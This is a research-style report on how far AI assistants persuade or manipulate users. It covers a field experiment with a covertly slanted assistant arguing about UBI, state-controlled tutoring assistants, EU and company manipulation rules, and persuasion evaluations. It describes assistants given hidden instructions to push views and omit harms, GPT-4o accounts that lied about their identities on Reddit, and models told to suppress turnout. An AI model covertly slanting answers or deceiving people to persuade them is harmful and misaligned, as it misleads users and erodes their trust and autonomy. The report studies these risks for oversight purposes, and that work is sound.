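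Over the whole period, UBI came up in about 3.4 per cent of the slanted group's conversations. Some of those mentions hardly counted as persuasion; for example, the assistant often acknowledged UBI's benefits before arguing against it. Only 44 per cent of the group had a conversation in which the assistant clearly argued its assigned side.

One reason was what users chose to discuss. Economic problems appeared in 1.8 per cent of conversations on the platform, and everyday matters of money and work in 4.5 per cent. A slant on other political issues would have had even fewer chances to appear, because the war in Iran came up in 0.7 per cent of conversations, immigration in 0.3 per cent and abortion in 0.04 per cent.

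It probably mattered at least as much that the assistant seldom mentioned UBI. A classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) identified about 18 conversations per participant in which a user's message could have led the assistant to raise UBI. The slanted assistant mentioned it in only 11 per cent of them, or about two per participant. If it had done so in all of them, it would have raised the subject about nine times as often, though many of those mentions would presumably have seemed odd.

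Commercial data also suggest that political conversations are usually uncommon. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that in one week, 5.75 per cent of American conversations with its assistant Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues, broadly defined. About 0.51 per cent concerned elections or voting, and in 0.01 per cent users asked whom or what to vote for. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* uses a narrower definition, which covers about half a per cent of conversations, and finds that only 3 per cent of those end in advice or a recommendation.

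These shares can rise quickly. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) puts politics at about 10 per cent of American conversations on Election Day and elections at more than 5 per cent, roughly ten times the share in the earlier week. People were much more likely to ask for help deciding in lower-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. People tend to know little about these contests, so a hidden slant could have more effect there than in a presidential race. The field experiment ended in early October, before any such surge.

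A week before the field experiment's release, Tadepalli (2026) argued in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there was no evidence of AI persuasion outside studies, despite the large effects inside them. Rare exposure would help explain the lack of evidence. But an effect of 0.034 SD would be nearly impossible to detect without a randomised control group, so the absence of visible cases doesn't show that no one is trying to persuade people with AI.

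### How little it did when it came up

Rare exposure explains only part of the gap. Among people who completed the final survey, assignment to the slanted assistant raised the share who had encountered a real argument for its side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect of 0.034 SD by 0.51 gives about 0.07 SD per person reached (95 per cent interval 0.00 to 0.14). If the people reached had moved as far as those in the overt conversation, the average effect across the whole group would have been about 0.18 SD.

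The tenfold gap between the two treatments is thus roughly a factor of two because the argument never reached some people, times a factor of five because it had less effect on those it did reach.

The most obvious reason for the weakness is that the slanted assistant said little about UBI. In a typical conversation where it raised UBI, the sentences naming UBI totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt conversation. Someone who asked for help with a budget may also skim past a remark about national policy, and is unlikely to raise an objection that the assistant could answer.

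Timing probably contributed too. People in the overt group answered the survey immediately after their conversation, while others might have last seen a mention of UBI weeks earlier. Among those who had a conversation in the 24 hours before the survey where UBI could have come up, the estimated effect per person reached was 0.14 SD, twice the full-sample estimate. Velez and colleagues warn against reading this as causal, because users' own behaviour determined who was in that group.

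The overt effect would presumably have faded too, to about 0.14 SD after a month if it faded as fast as GPT-4o's effect in the large British study. The researchers cancelled a second survey, planned for four weeks later, because the first effect was so small. Nobody therefore knows how much of the 0.36 SD lasted.

People with more exposure to the slanted assistant were not detectably more persuaded. The researchers replayed each person's earlier conversations to predict how often the assistant would have a chance to persuade them. The third of people with the most predicted chances went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the lowest third, but the two groups' views shifted by about the same amount. This is only weak evidence that repetition has no effect, because if every persuasive conversation had the same small effect, the two groups would differ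 by only about 0.03 SD, too little for a study of this size to detect.

A pilot on the same platform gives a better idea of what a hidden slant can do when users properly discuss the subject. In July, the researchers paid participants to talk with an assistant about social media. Half of the assistants had hidden instructions to argue that social media benefits mental health, to leave out the harms unless the user raised them, and to steer web searches towards favourable evidence. The others gave a balanced account.

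The slanted version moved opinion by 0.17 SD, about five times the main result for UBI, although the issue and the comparison group were different. The effect was 0.10 SD after three weeks. By nine weeks it was only 0.03 SD, which could be due to chance.

The strongest effects were on two statements about harm, including the statement that scientists agree social media is bad for mental health. People who had used the slanted version still agreed with that statement less eight weeks later, by about 0.1 SD. The researchers did not preregister the pilot and tested five statements several times, so this result could be due to chance. But it would make sense if leaving out evidence mainly changes what people think the evidence is.

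This pilot resembles a doctrine-tuned assistant more closely than the UBI experiment does. When a student asks such an assistant how the government handled a flood, it can slant its answer without waiting for a chance to raise the subject.

### What users noticed

At the end of the eight weeks, people with the slanted assistant were more likely to say that the platform had tried to persuade them (by 0.13 SD) and that it felt biased (by 0.12 SD). They were less willing to recommend it to a friend or to keep using it (by 0.11 SD each). All four differences are small and barely significant after adjusting for the number of questions.

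In standard deviations, though, each of them is more than three times as large as the effect on opinion. On these figures, a company that tried this would annoy its users more than it would persuade them.

Participants' behaviour gives less reason to expect a backlash. People with the slanted assistant trusted the platform as much as the others did and sent about as many messages. But the weekly payment gave them a reason to continue, so the difference might have been larger if they could have chosen freely between assistants.

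Participants noticed open persuasion far more than the hidden slant. They rated the overt conversation 1.55 SD higher for trying to persuade them, and 1.28 SD higher for bias, than the control group rated a chat about autumn. It still shifted their views ten times as far as the hidden slant did. Noticing an attempt to persuade evidently doesn't prevent it from working, which fits the finding of Fisher and colleagues, although the warnings in the previous section did reduce persuasion when people read them before the conversation.

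The researchers also generated replies to 437 real opening messages under the overt instructions. They scored these and the original replies with a reward model, a program trained to predict which answers users prefer. The original replies scored higher in 67 per cent of pairs. If the reward model is accurate, a company that pushed UBI harder would make its product less attractive to users.

### Reasons the result may be too high or too low

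Several features of the experiment made persuasion easier. Opinion on UBI should be easy to move, and the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create openings for persuasion. Payment kept people talking to an assistant they might otherwise have used less or abandoned. An assistant given a similar instruction about abortion or a presidential candidate would probably have had fewer openings and met firmer views.

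Other features made persuasion less likely. The assistant could make only a brief remark, but a company determined to persuade users could let it say more. The slant came only from a system prompt. The model had no post-training for persuasion, which had made some models more persuasive in the British experiments. The assistant had no instructions to favour slanted sources on UBI. Participants knew they were in a study and had read in the consent form that they might see persuasive material, so they may have been more alert than ordinary users.

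Velez and colleagues suggest that a company could instead push users generally left or right across many subjects. That would give it more chances to influence them, but would also leave more evidence for outsiders to find. Their experiment covered only one policy, so it can't show whether many small slants would together change a user's outlook.

The sample also limits the conclusions, but it is harder to tell whether it made the effect larger or smaller. Only a tiny fraction of the people invited took part, and they were more Democratic and voted more often than registered voters overall. Politically engaged people usually have firmer opinions, which could make them harder to persuade, but they may also raise political subjects more often, which would expose them to more of the slant. All the participants were American adults who could use other assistants and had nothing to fear from disagreeing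 with this one.

The effect was 0.057 SD among opponents of UBI, whom the assistant argued towards it, and 0.022 SD among supporters. The assistant also worked in arguments for UBI more easily than arguments against it. A sponsor whose doctrine consists of promises and achievements may therefore find more natural openings than one that mainly wants to discredit something. But the researchers made this comparison after seeing the results, and the difference could be due to chance.

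### An assistant that people can't avoid

The experiment tested the case of a sponsor that has to hide its aims and keep its customers. A government that made an assistant compulsory would have less need to do either.

Governments have begun to put commercial AI assistants into schools, for reasons that may have nothing to do with doctrine. In December 2025, xAI (2025) announced a plan with the government of El Salvador to bring Grok to more than 5,000 public schools and over a million students within two years. xAI says the purpose is personalised tutoring aligned with the curriculum. Whoever controls such a tutor's instructions can reach students who did not choose to use it and who have to discuss the subjects on their timetable.

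Compulsory use would ensure exposure, but this alone would add little. If every user had seen the brief arguments about UBI, the average effect would have risen only from 0.034 to about 0.07 SD. The type of conversation would matter more. A lesson on the economy is a long exchange about the subject itself, so the 0.17 SD effect from the social media pilot is a better starting point for estimating its influence than the effect of a passing remark. The pilot's effect disappeared within nine weeks, but schools can repeat lessons, as Chinese schools did with their politics textbooks for three years. No experiment has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations with a slanted assistant add up in the same way.

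A doctrine that covers many subjects would come up far more often than UBI, even when people use the assistant as they like. Someone who has ten conversations a week and raises politics, policy or social issues at the same rate as American users of Claude would have about 30 such conversations a year. The assistant could slant its answers in all of them without changing the subject. Because the user raised the topic herself, she would have less reason to suspect an agenda than Grok's users did when they asked about baseball and it changed the subject.

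If the assistant had no rivals, users who found it biased could not switch to another one, so the fall in their willingness to use it would do the sponsor little harm. They would also find it harder to discover what the assistant had left out. Participants in the American experiment could ask another chatbot the same question or look it up, and some of them probably did.

Compulsion has disadvantages for the sponsor too. It makes the sponsor's purpose obvious, which could weaken the effect. In the British disclosure experiment, people who knew that a model had instructions to persuade them changed their views about half as much. Chinese students' dislike of their compulsory political courses suggests that many would pay as little attention as they could. If the assistant mostly repeated what they had already heard at school and on television, it might also have little left to change.

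These considerations conflict, and the field experiment can't show how they balance out. It gives good reason to expect that occasional hidden remarks will have little effect on people's beliefs when they use an assistant for other things. It is much less informative about an assistant that teaches the subject, because participants in the main experiment never had to ask the assistant about UBI.

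## How manipulation risk is tested and what the tests leave out

Before OpenAI releases a powerful model, it estimates how likely the model is to help someone build a biological weapon or attack computer networks, and how severe the harm would be. It makes no such estimate for manipulation. Google has set a threshold for manipulation but calls it exploratory. The companies' caution is understandable because a chatbot's effect depends so much on the setting, as the gap between open and hidden persuasion in the field experiment shows.

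### What counts as manipulation under current rules

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It applies even if the operator did not intend the distortion. Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

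These conditions fit a chatbot that persuades a pensioner to hand over her savings better than one that praises a government. Someone who comes to think better of the government's flood relief has hardly made a decision, and a prosecutor would struggle to show that the change of opinion seriously harmed anyone. The Act also covers only systems sold or used in the EU.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, deals with influence on a larger scale. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, which gives them a recognised way to meet the AI Act's requirements for models with "systemic risk". Signatories must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation includes distorting the beliefs of large populations as well as their behaviour, especially when people can't tell they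 are being influenced. Signatories must also set measurable risk tiers and decide before release whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce the underlying requirements in August 2026.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The small Qwen model that South-Central Minzu University adapted for its ethnic-affairs course took far fewer. So did Llama 3.1 8B, which researchers made about as persuasive as an early version of GPT-4o by choosing among its draft replies.

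Persuasion used to be a main category in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved it to the company's written rules for how models should behave, its limits on political campaigning with its products, and its investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now regard persuasion as an issue for society and regulators.

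OpenAI (2026) has since returned to manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May to explain how the company complies with Californian and European law. The framework defines the risk as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including through influence operations and election interference. It sets three tiers of capability for each of the other main risks but none for manipulation, so no manipulation test result would automatically trigger action. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release suits many of these risks better than testing beforehand.

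Monitoring by the provider is a reasonable safeguard against an influence operation run through ChatGPT accounts, because OpenAI can see what the accounts ask for. But OpenAI can't tell from its records whether anyone who read the resulting posts changed their mind. Monitoring also doesn't protect users when the provider itself has slanted the assistant.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold that a model reaches if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, to a degree that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Google also sets a lower alert level. When a model reaches the alert level, Google assesses how close it is to the threshold and plans a response, which may mean adding safeguards or, if the danger still looks distant, revising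 the alert level. A model that reaches the threshold needs a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before general release.

Google has not published what effect size it would count as "substantial". It recommends fairly moderate security for models that reach that level, partly because harm from manipulation develops slowly and society can defend itself.

Google's threshold concerns outsiders who misuse a model, because Google considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against its own staff. Yet xAI blamed an employee for Grok's replies about South Africa. The slant of a doctrine-tuned assistant may also be its owner's policy, and access restrictions don't prevent that because the owner sets them.

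The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no threshold for persuasion because Anthropic considered the capability too poorly understood to support commitments. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. It has also signed the EU code, which requires it to assess its most capable models for harmful manipulation regardless of its own policy.

### What the companies' tests measured

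To test its o1 model in 2024, OpenAI had models write arguments like those on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Contractors rated these against arguments by human users. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) puts GPT-4o at about the 78th percentile. OpenAI classed o1 as a medium risk for persuasion.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, object that the raters judged only how persuasive the arguments seemed. Earlier research found that such judgements rarely track how much a message changes people's minds, so the test could have greatly overestimated or underestimated how persuasive the arguments were.

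Researchers in Zurich later had GPT-4o post on the forum itself without telling its users. According to Linch, the model's accounts changed people's minds more often than 98 per cent of users did. This percentile and the earlier one come from different measures, so the gap between them may not reflect a real difference in ability. Linch was more struck by how readily the accounts lied, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. The researchers dropped the study after a public outcry. Companies can't easily include such lies in an ethical test, though real manipulators would be willing to use them.

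Anthropic's 2024 test measured actual changes of opinion. People rated a claim, read an argument by a human or a model, and rated the claim again. Claude 3 did about as well as the human writers. Chen and colleagues consider the method sound in principle but note that people who read the human arguments were much more likely to be repeat participants. Anthropic also compared human and AI arguments across different claims, so the choice of claims could have created or hidden a difference in persuasiveness.

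*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes a more recent and considerably more thorough evaluation by Google, consisting of nine studies with over 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants first rated their attitude toward a subject such as investments or dietary supplements. Researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions: material without AI, a model not told to manipulate them, or a model explicitly told to do so. Afterwards, participants rated their attitude again and made a choice, for instance in a simulated investment.

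The researchers measured efficacy (whether the model changed minds) separately from propensity (how often it tried manipulative tactics). The model was most manipulative when told to be. It was least effective on health. Success on one subject did not predict success on another, so a company can't assume that a model's test results on investments also hold for politics.

Comparing the two AI conditions isolates the effect of the operator's instructions, which makes it useful for studying doctrine-tuned assistants. Counting manipulative tactics is less useful because an assistant might accurately describe the rescue effort after a flood but leave out the death toll, without using any recognisable tactic.

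Governments have tested persuasion too. Researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and several universities ran the experiments with elite debaters. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) first reported them in June, based on 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. As in Google's studies, the researchers recruited people to have the conversations, so neither set of results shows how many would have had them without being recruited.

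### Receiving a message and accepting it

Chen and colleagues build that missing step into their framework. Following the political scientist John Zaller, they divide persuasion into two steps: a voter has to receive a message, then accept it. The cost of persuading one person is then

cost per person reached ÷ effect per person reached

In two experiments with 10,417 Americans in total, some participants chatted with Claude models that argued for positions on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage, while others watched campaign videos. The chatbots and the videos were about equally persuasive. In the first experiment, both raised support for cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points immediately, and support was still about 5 points higher a month later.

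The researchers then estimated the cost of reaching people. For video, they used a price of $50 per thousand views of an unskippable YouTube advert, based on practitioners' estimates from the 2024 election. For the chatbot, they bought adverts on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to it, bought others that also offered a $1 reward, and calculated the price of recruiting people through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research.

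| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded person |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advert | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, through adverts | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, through adverts with a $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The published version puts the top of the chatbot range at $75, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*

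The third column largely determines the result. People watch a video more attentively in an experiment than they watch an advert at home, so Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the effect would remain outside the experiment. The median answer was 14 per cent and the lowest 1 per cent. The researchers used the 1 per cent, which reduced the effect of an advert from 5 points to 0.05, but made no reduction for the chatbot. With the experts' median, the advert's effect would be 0.7 points and it would cost about $7 per persuaded person, far less than the chatbot. The researchers acknowledge that they used different assumptions for the advert and the chatbot, and that people recruited through Meta were less engaged than those on Prolific.

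The term "persuaded person" also needs careful reading. Chen and colleagues sometimes write of the cost per vote, but they measured how people answered a question about tuition fees.

Models have improved since, and in their 2026 experiments Chen and colleagues found that newer models had an immediate effect of about 20 points on the same tuition question. If the same share of that effect lasted a month, the chatbot's cost would fall to between $31 and $47. Reaching people would still cost the same, and reaching many of them would be just as difficult. Prolific had about 110,000 active American users, enough for 5,500 persuaded people. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advert with a reward, 73 (0.9 per cent) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

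All these estimates describe an outside campaign that has to buy attention, but a company or government that runs a popular assistant already has its users' attention. Running the model cost Chen and colleagues about $0.05 per conversation, so with a lasting effect of 5 points, persuading one person would cost the provider about $1. That assumes the user wanted to talk about the subject, and such conversations were rare in the field experiment.

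### Five measurements of belief change

An evaluator who wants to know how many people an assistant really convinces needs more than the two steps.

| Measurement | What it has to establish | A suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| Slant in outputs | How answers differ from a neutral assistant's, including what they omit | Audit with questions that real users ask |
| Exposure | How many users get slanted answers, and how often | Conversation records |
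| Effect once exposed | How far those users' views move | Random assignment to a slanted or neutral assistant |
| Durability | How much of the change remains months later | Repeat survey |
| Sincerity | How much of the change is in private belief | List experiment, or behaviour that carries a cost |

If the audit finds a slant, the other four measurements give the number of lasting private changes:

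N · e · a · d · s

The estimate multiplies the number of users (N), the share exposed (e), the effect on each exposed user (a), the share of that effect that lasts (d), and the share that reflects private belief (s). Errors in these terms also multiply. If an evaluator's guess for each of the last four could be wrong by a factor of two, the estimate could be 16 times too high or too low.

Audits of Chinese assistants mainly measure how slanted their answers are. Persuasion experiments measure the effect on beliefs and sometimes how long it lasts. List experiments in China have examined whether people sincerely hold the views they report, but without any chatbot. The field experiment combined slant, exposure and effect, but left largely open how long the effect lasts and whether the reported beliefs are sincere.

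### A separate test for deterrence

An assistant could discourage dissent and still score zero on all five measurements. In Huang's 2016 experiment, propaganda made respondents less willing to protest, but an evaluator who had asked them only about approval would have concluded that it had failed.

Evaluators therefore need to ask whether users think the sponsor can enforce its will, and to give them a real chance to criticise the sponsor. The earlier design for separating belief change from signalling includes both. This is still relevant to the risk as OpenAI and Google define it, since both definitions include effects on behaviour.

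Averages can also mislead because people's decisions to protest depend on one another. The sociologist Mark Granovetter illustrated this with 100 people in a square. One will riot whatever the others do, one will join if one person is already rioting, one if two are, and so on up to 99. All 100 end up rioting. If the person who needed one other rioter now needs two, the average threshold rises by only 0.01, but the riot stops at one person.

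Real crowds are less finely balanced, but an evaluator should still ask users how many others would have to act before they joined in, and look at the whole spread of answers. An assistant that made the boldest users wait for slightly more people to act before joining could do more to prevent a protest than one that frightened people who would have stayed home anyway.

### Ten million users

Suppose an assistant has ten million users and its owner wants to change their views on a policy such as universal basic income. The table applies the field experiment's yes-or-no results to these users, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

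| Scenario | Effect (percentage points) | Changed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has one openly persuasive conversation | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) | 2,100,000 (1,690,000 to 2,490,000) |
| One per cent choose to have it | 21 among those who do | 21,000 (16,900 to 24,900) |
| Everyone uses an assistant with a hidden slant | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 100,000 (−160,000 to 370,000) |

The first figure applies an experimental result to a whole population. The second also accounts for exposure. The one per cent exposure rate is a guess, but it is close to the 0.9 per cent of people who talked to Chen and colleagues' chatbot after seeing an advert. According to Tadepalli, one campaign in the 2026 US midterms reported that 1.7 per cent of targeted voters answered its texting chatbot, and that 10 to 20 per cent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, 17,000 to 34,000 out of ten million targeted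 people would have a long exchange.

The 1-point effect in the third scenario is an intent-to-treat effect, so it already accounts for incomplete exposure. It is also the least certain figure. Its interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with no changed answers or a small backlash, as well as with 370,000 changed answers.

If the 1-point estimate is right, the hidden slant changes nearly five times as many answers as the open conversation that only 1 per cent of users choose. Both would change the same number of answers if about 4.8 per cent of users chose the open conversation.

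Neither total measures lasting belief. If the effect of the open conversations faded as GPT-4o's did in the large British study, 7,600 to 8,800 of the 21,000 changes would remain after a month. If a third of those were people giving the safe answer, 5,000 to 5,900 people would have privately changed their minds. The 100,000 figure needs similar reductions, but nobody has measured how long that effect lasts, and it may last only while the slanted conversations continue.

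### The dispute over how large the risk is

In September 2026, Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at Oxford, published *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* in Transformer, a publication about AI policy. Simon (2026) accepts that chatbots can change minds in experiments, but calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Simon says it is harder to get someone's attention or change a view they already hold.

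In an earlier piece, *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon points out that researchers paid their participants to talk to the models. He expects people to discount chatbots they distrust, as they already do with politicians and newspapers. The experiments with warnings partly support this expectation, since the warnings that worked reduced persuasion without ending it. He is more worried that governments and news media will erode trust in themselves by using AI carelessly.

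Tadepalli looks for effects in actual politics. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts in the midterms, and Republicans accounted for about 90 per cent of that. If the adverts had worked well, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence about chatbots, because polls miss for many reasons and an advert made with AI is still an advert. His other example, which is more relevant to covert campaigns, is that none of the five influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread.

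Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, concludes that current AI is somewhere between an ordinary person and an average professional in persuasiveness. He gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments, but he also thinks that, for practical and ethical reasons, experiments may understate what the models can do.

Others argue that modest effects are enough to pose a risk. In *Weaponising AI*, Olejnik (2026) thinks that AI has changed political persuasion mainly through scale, because campaigns can now produce large volumes of plausible, authoritative-sounding information without profiling anyone. Chen and colleagues (2026) warn that people increasingly rely on AI for political information and election advice, so whoever gained control of such a system could use that reliance for mass persuasion.

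Even a small effect could change the result of a close election. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of about six million. If ten million users were spread evenly among 150 million American voters, about 400,000 of them would live in a state of that size, and a 1-point effect would change 4,000 answers. If one in ten of those changes led someone to switch their vote from the winner to the runner-up, the 400 switched votes would move the margin by 800, enough to reverse the result.

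An experiment couldn't rule out a shift of 0.1 percentage points, because detecting one on an evenly split question would take nearly four million people in each of two groups. Sceptics can reply that almost anything, including the weather, could have decided an election that close. They can also point out that the conversations in the American election experiment seldom changed how people planned to vote.

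The argument from attention is weakening because more people are turning to assistants for everyday questions, so an assistant's owner needs to do less to find an audience. The leading chatbots already had an estimated 121 million daily users in March 2025, according to Chen and colleagues' 2025 paper.

The owner's influence over that audience depends on competition. If two assistants each have half the users and move opinion by 1 point in opposite directions, the overall effect is zero. If one company has all the users, or every permitted assistant has to follow the same official line, nothing offsets the slant. Simon's argument about bottlenecks therefore seems strongest for a campaign competing for attention and weakest for a government that controls all the assistants its citizens can use.

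### Evidence that could settle it

Exposure is the easiest part of the dispute to resolve because the providers already have the records. They could publish the share of users who ask about contested political subjects each month, how often those users return to the subject, and how both figures change before an election. Anthropic has published shares of conversations, but these are less informative because a few enthusiasts could account for most of the political ones.

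Second, researchers could measure the effect of a slant across many subjects over a longer period. They could repeat the field experiment for six months with an assistant that answers every political question from one side, and survey people each month. If Simon is right, the effect should stay close to the original experiment's, about 0.03 SD. If the effects of repeated conversations add up, it should keep growing. A final survey several months after the slant ended would show how much of the change in opinion had lasted.

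The same experiment could test whether it matters that people have only one provider. Half the participants would also get a second assistant with no slant, and the researchers would record whether they consulted it. If the slanted assistant had the same effect in both groups, competition would be a weaker safeguard than it appears. If the effect disappeared only among participants with the second assistant, control by one provider would matter more than how persuasive any one model is.

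Finally, researchers could measure whether models affect voter turnout, a more consequential outcome than opinion. 404 Media reports that the models in the American election experiment also had instructions to make their candidate's supporters more likely to vote and the other side's supporters less likely to. American states keep public records of who voted, but not how they voted, so a study of registered voters could check turnout without relying on self-reports. With 50,000 people in each of two groups, the study would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of about 0.9 percentage points if half of them normally voted.
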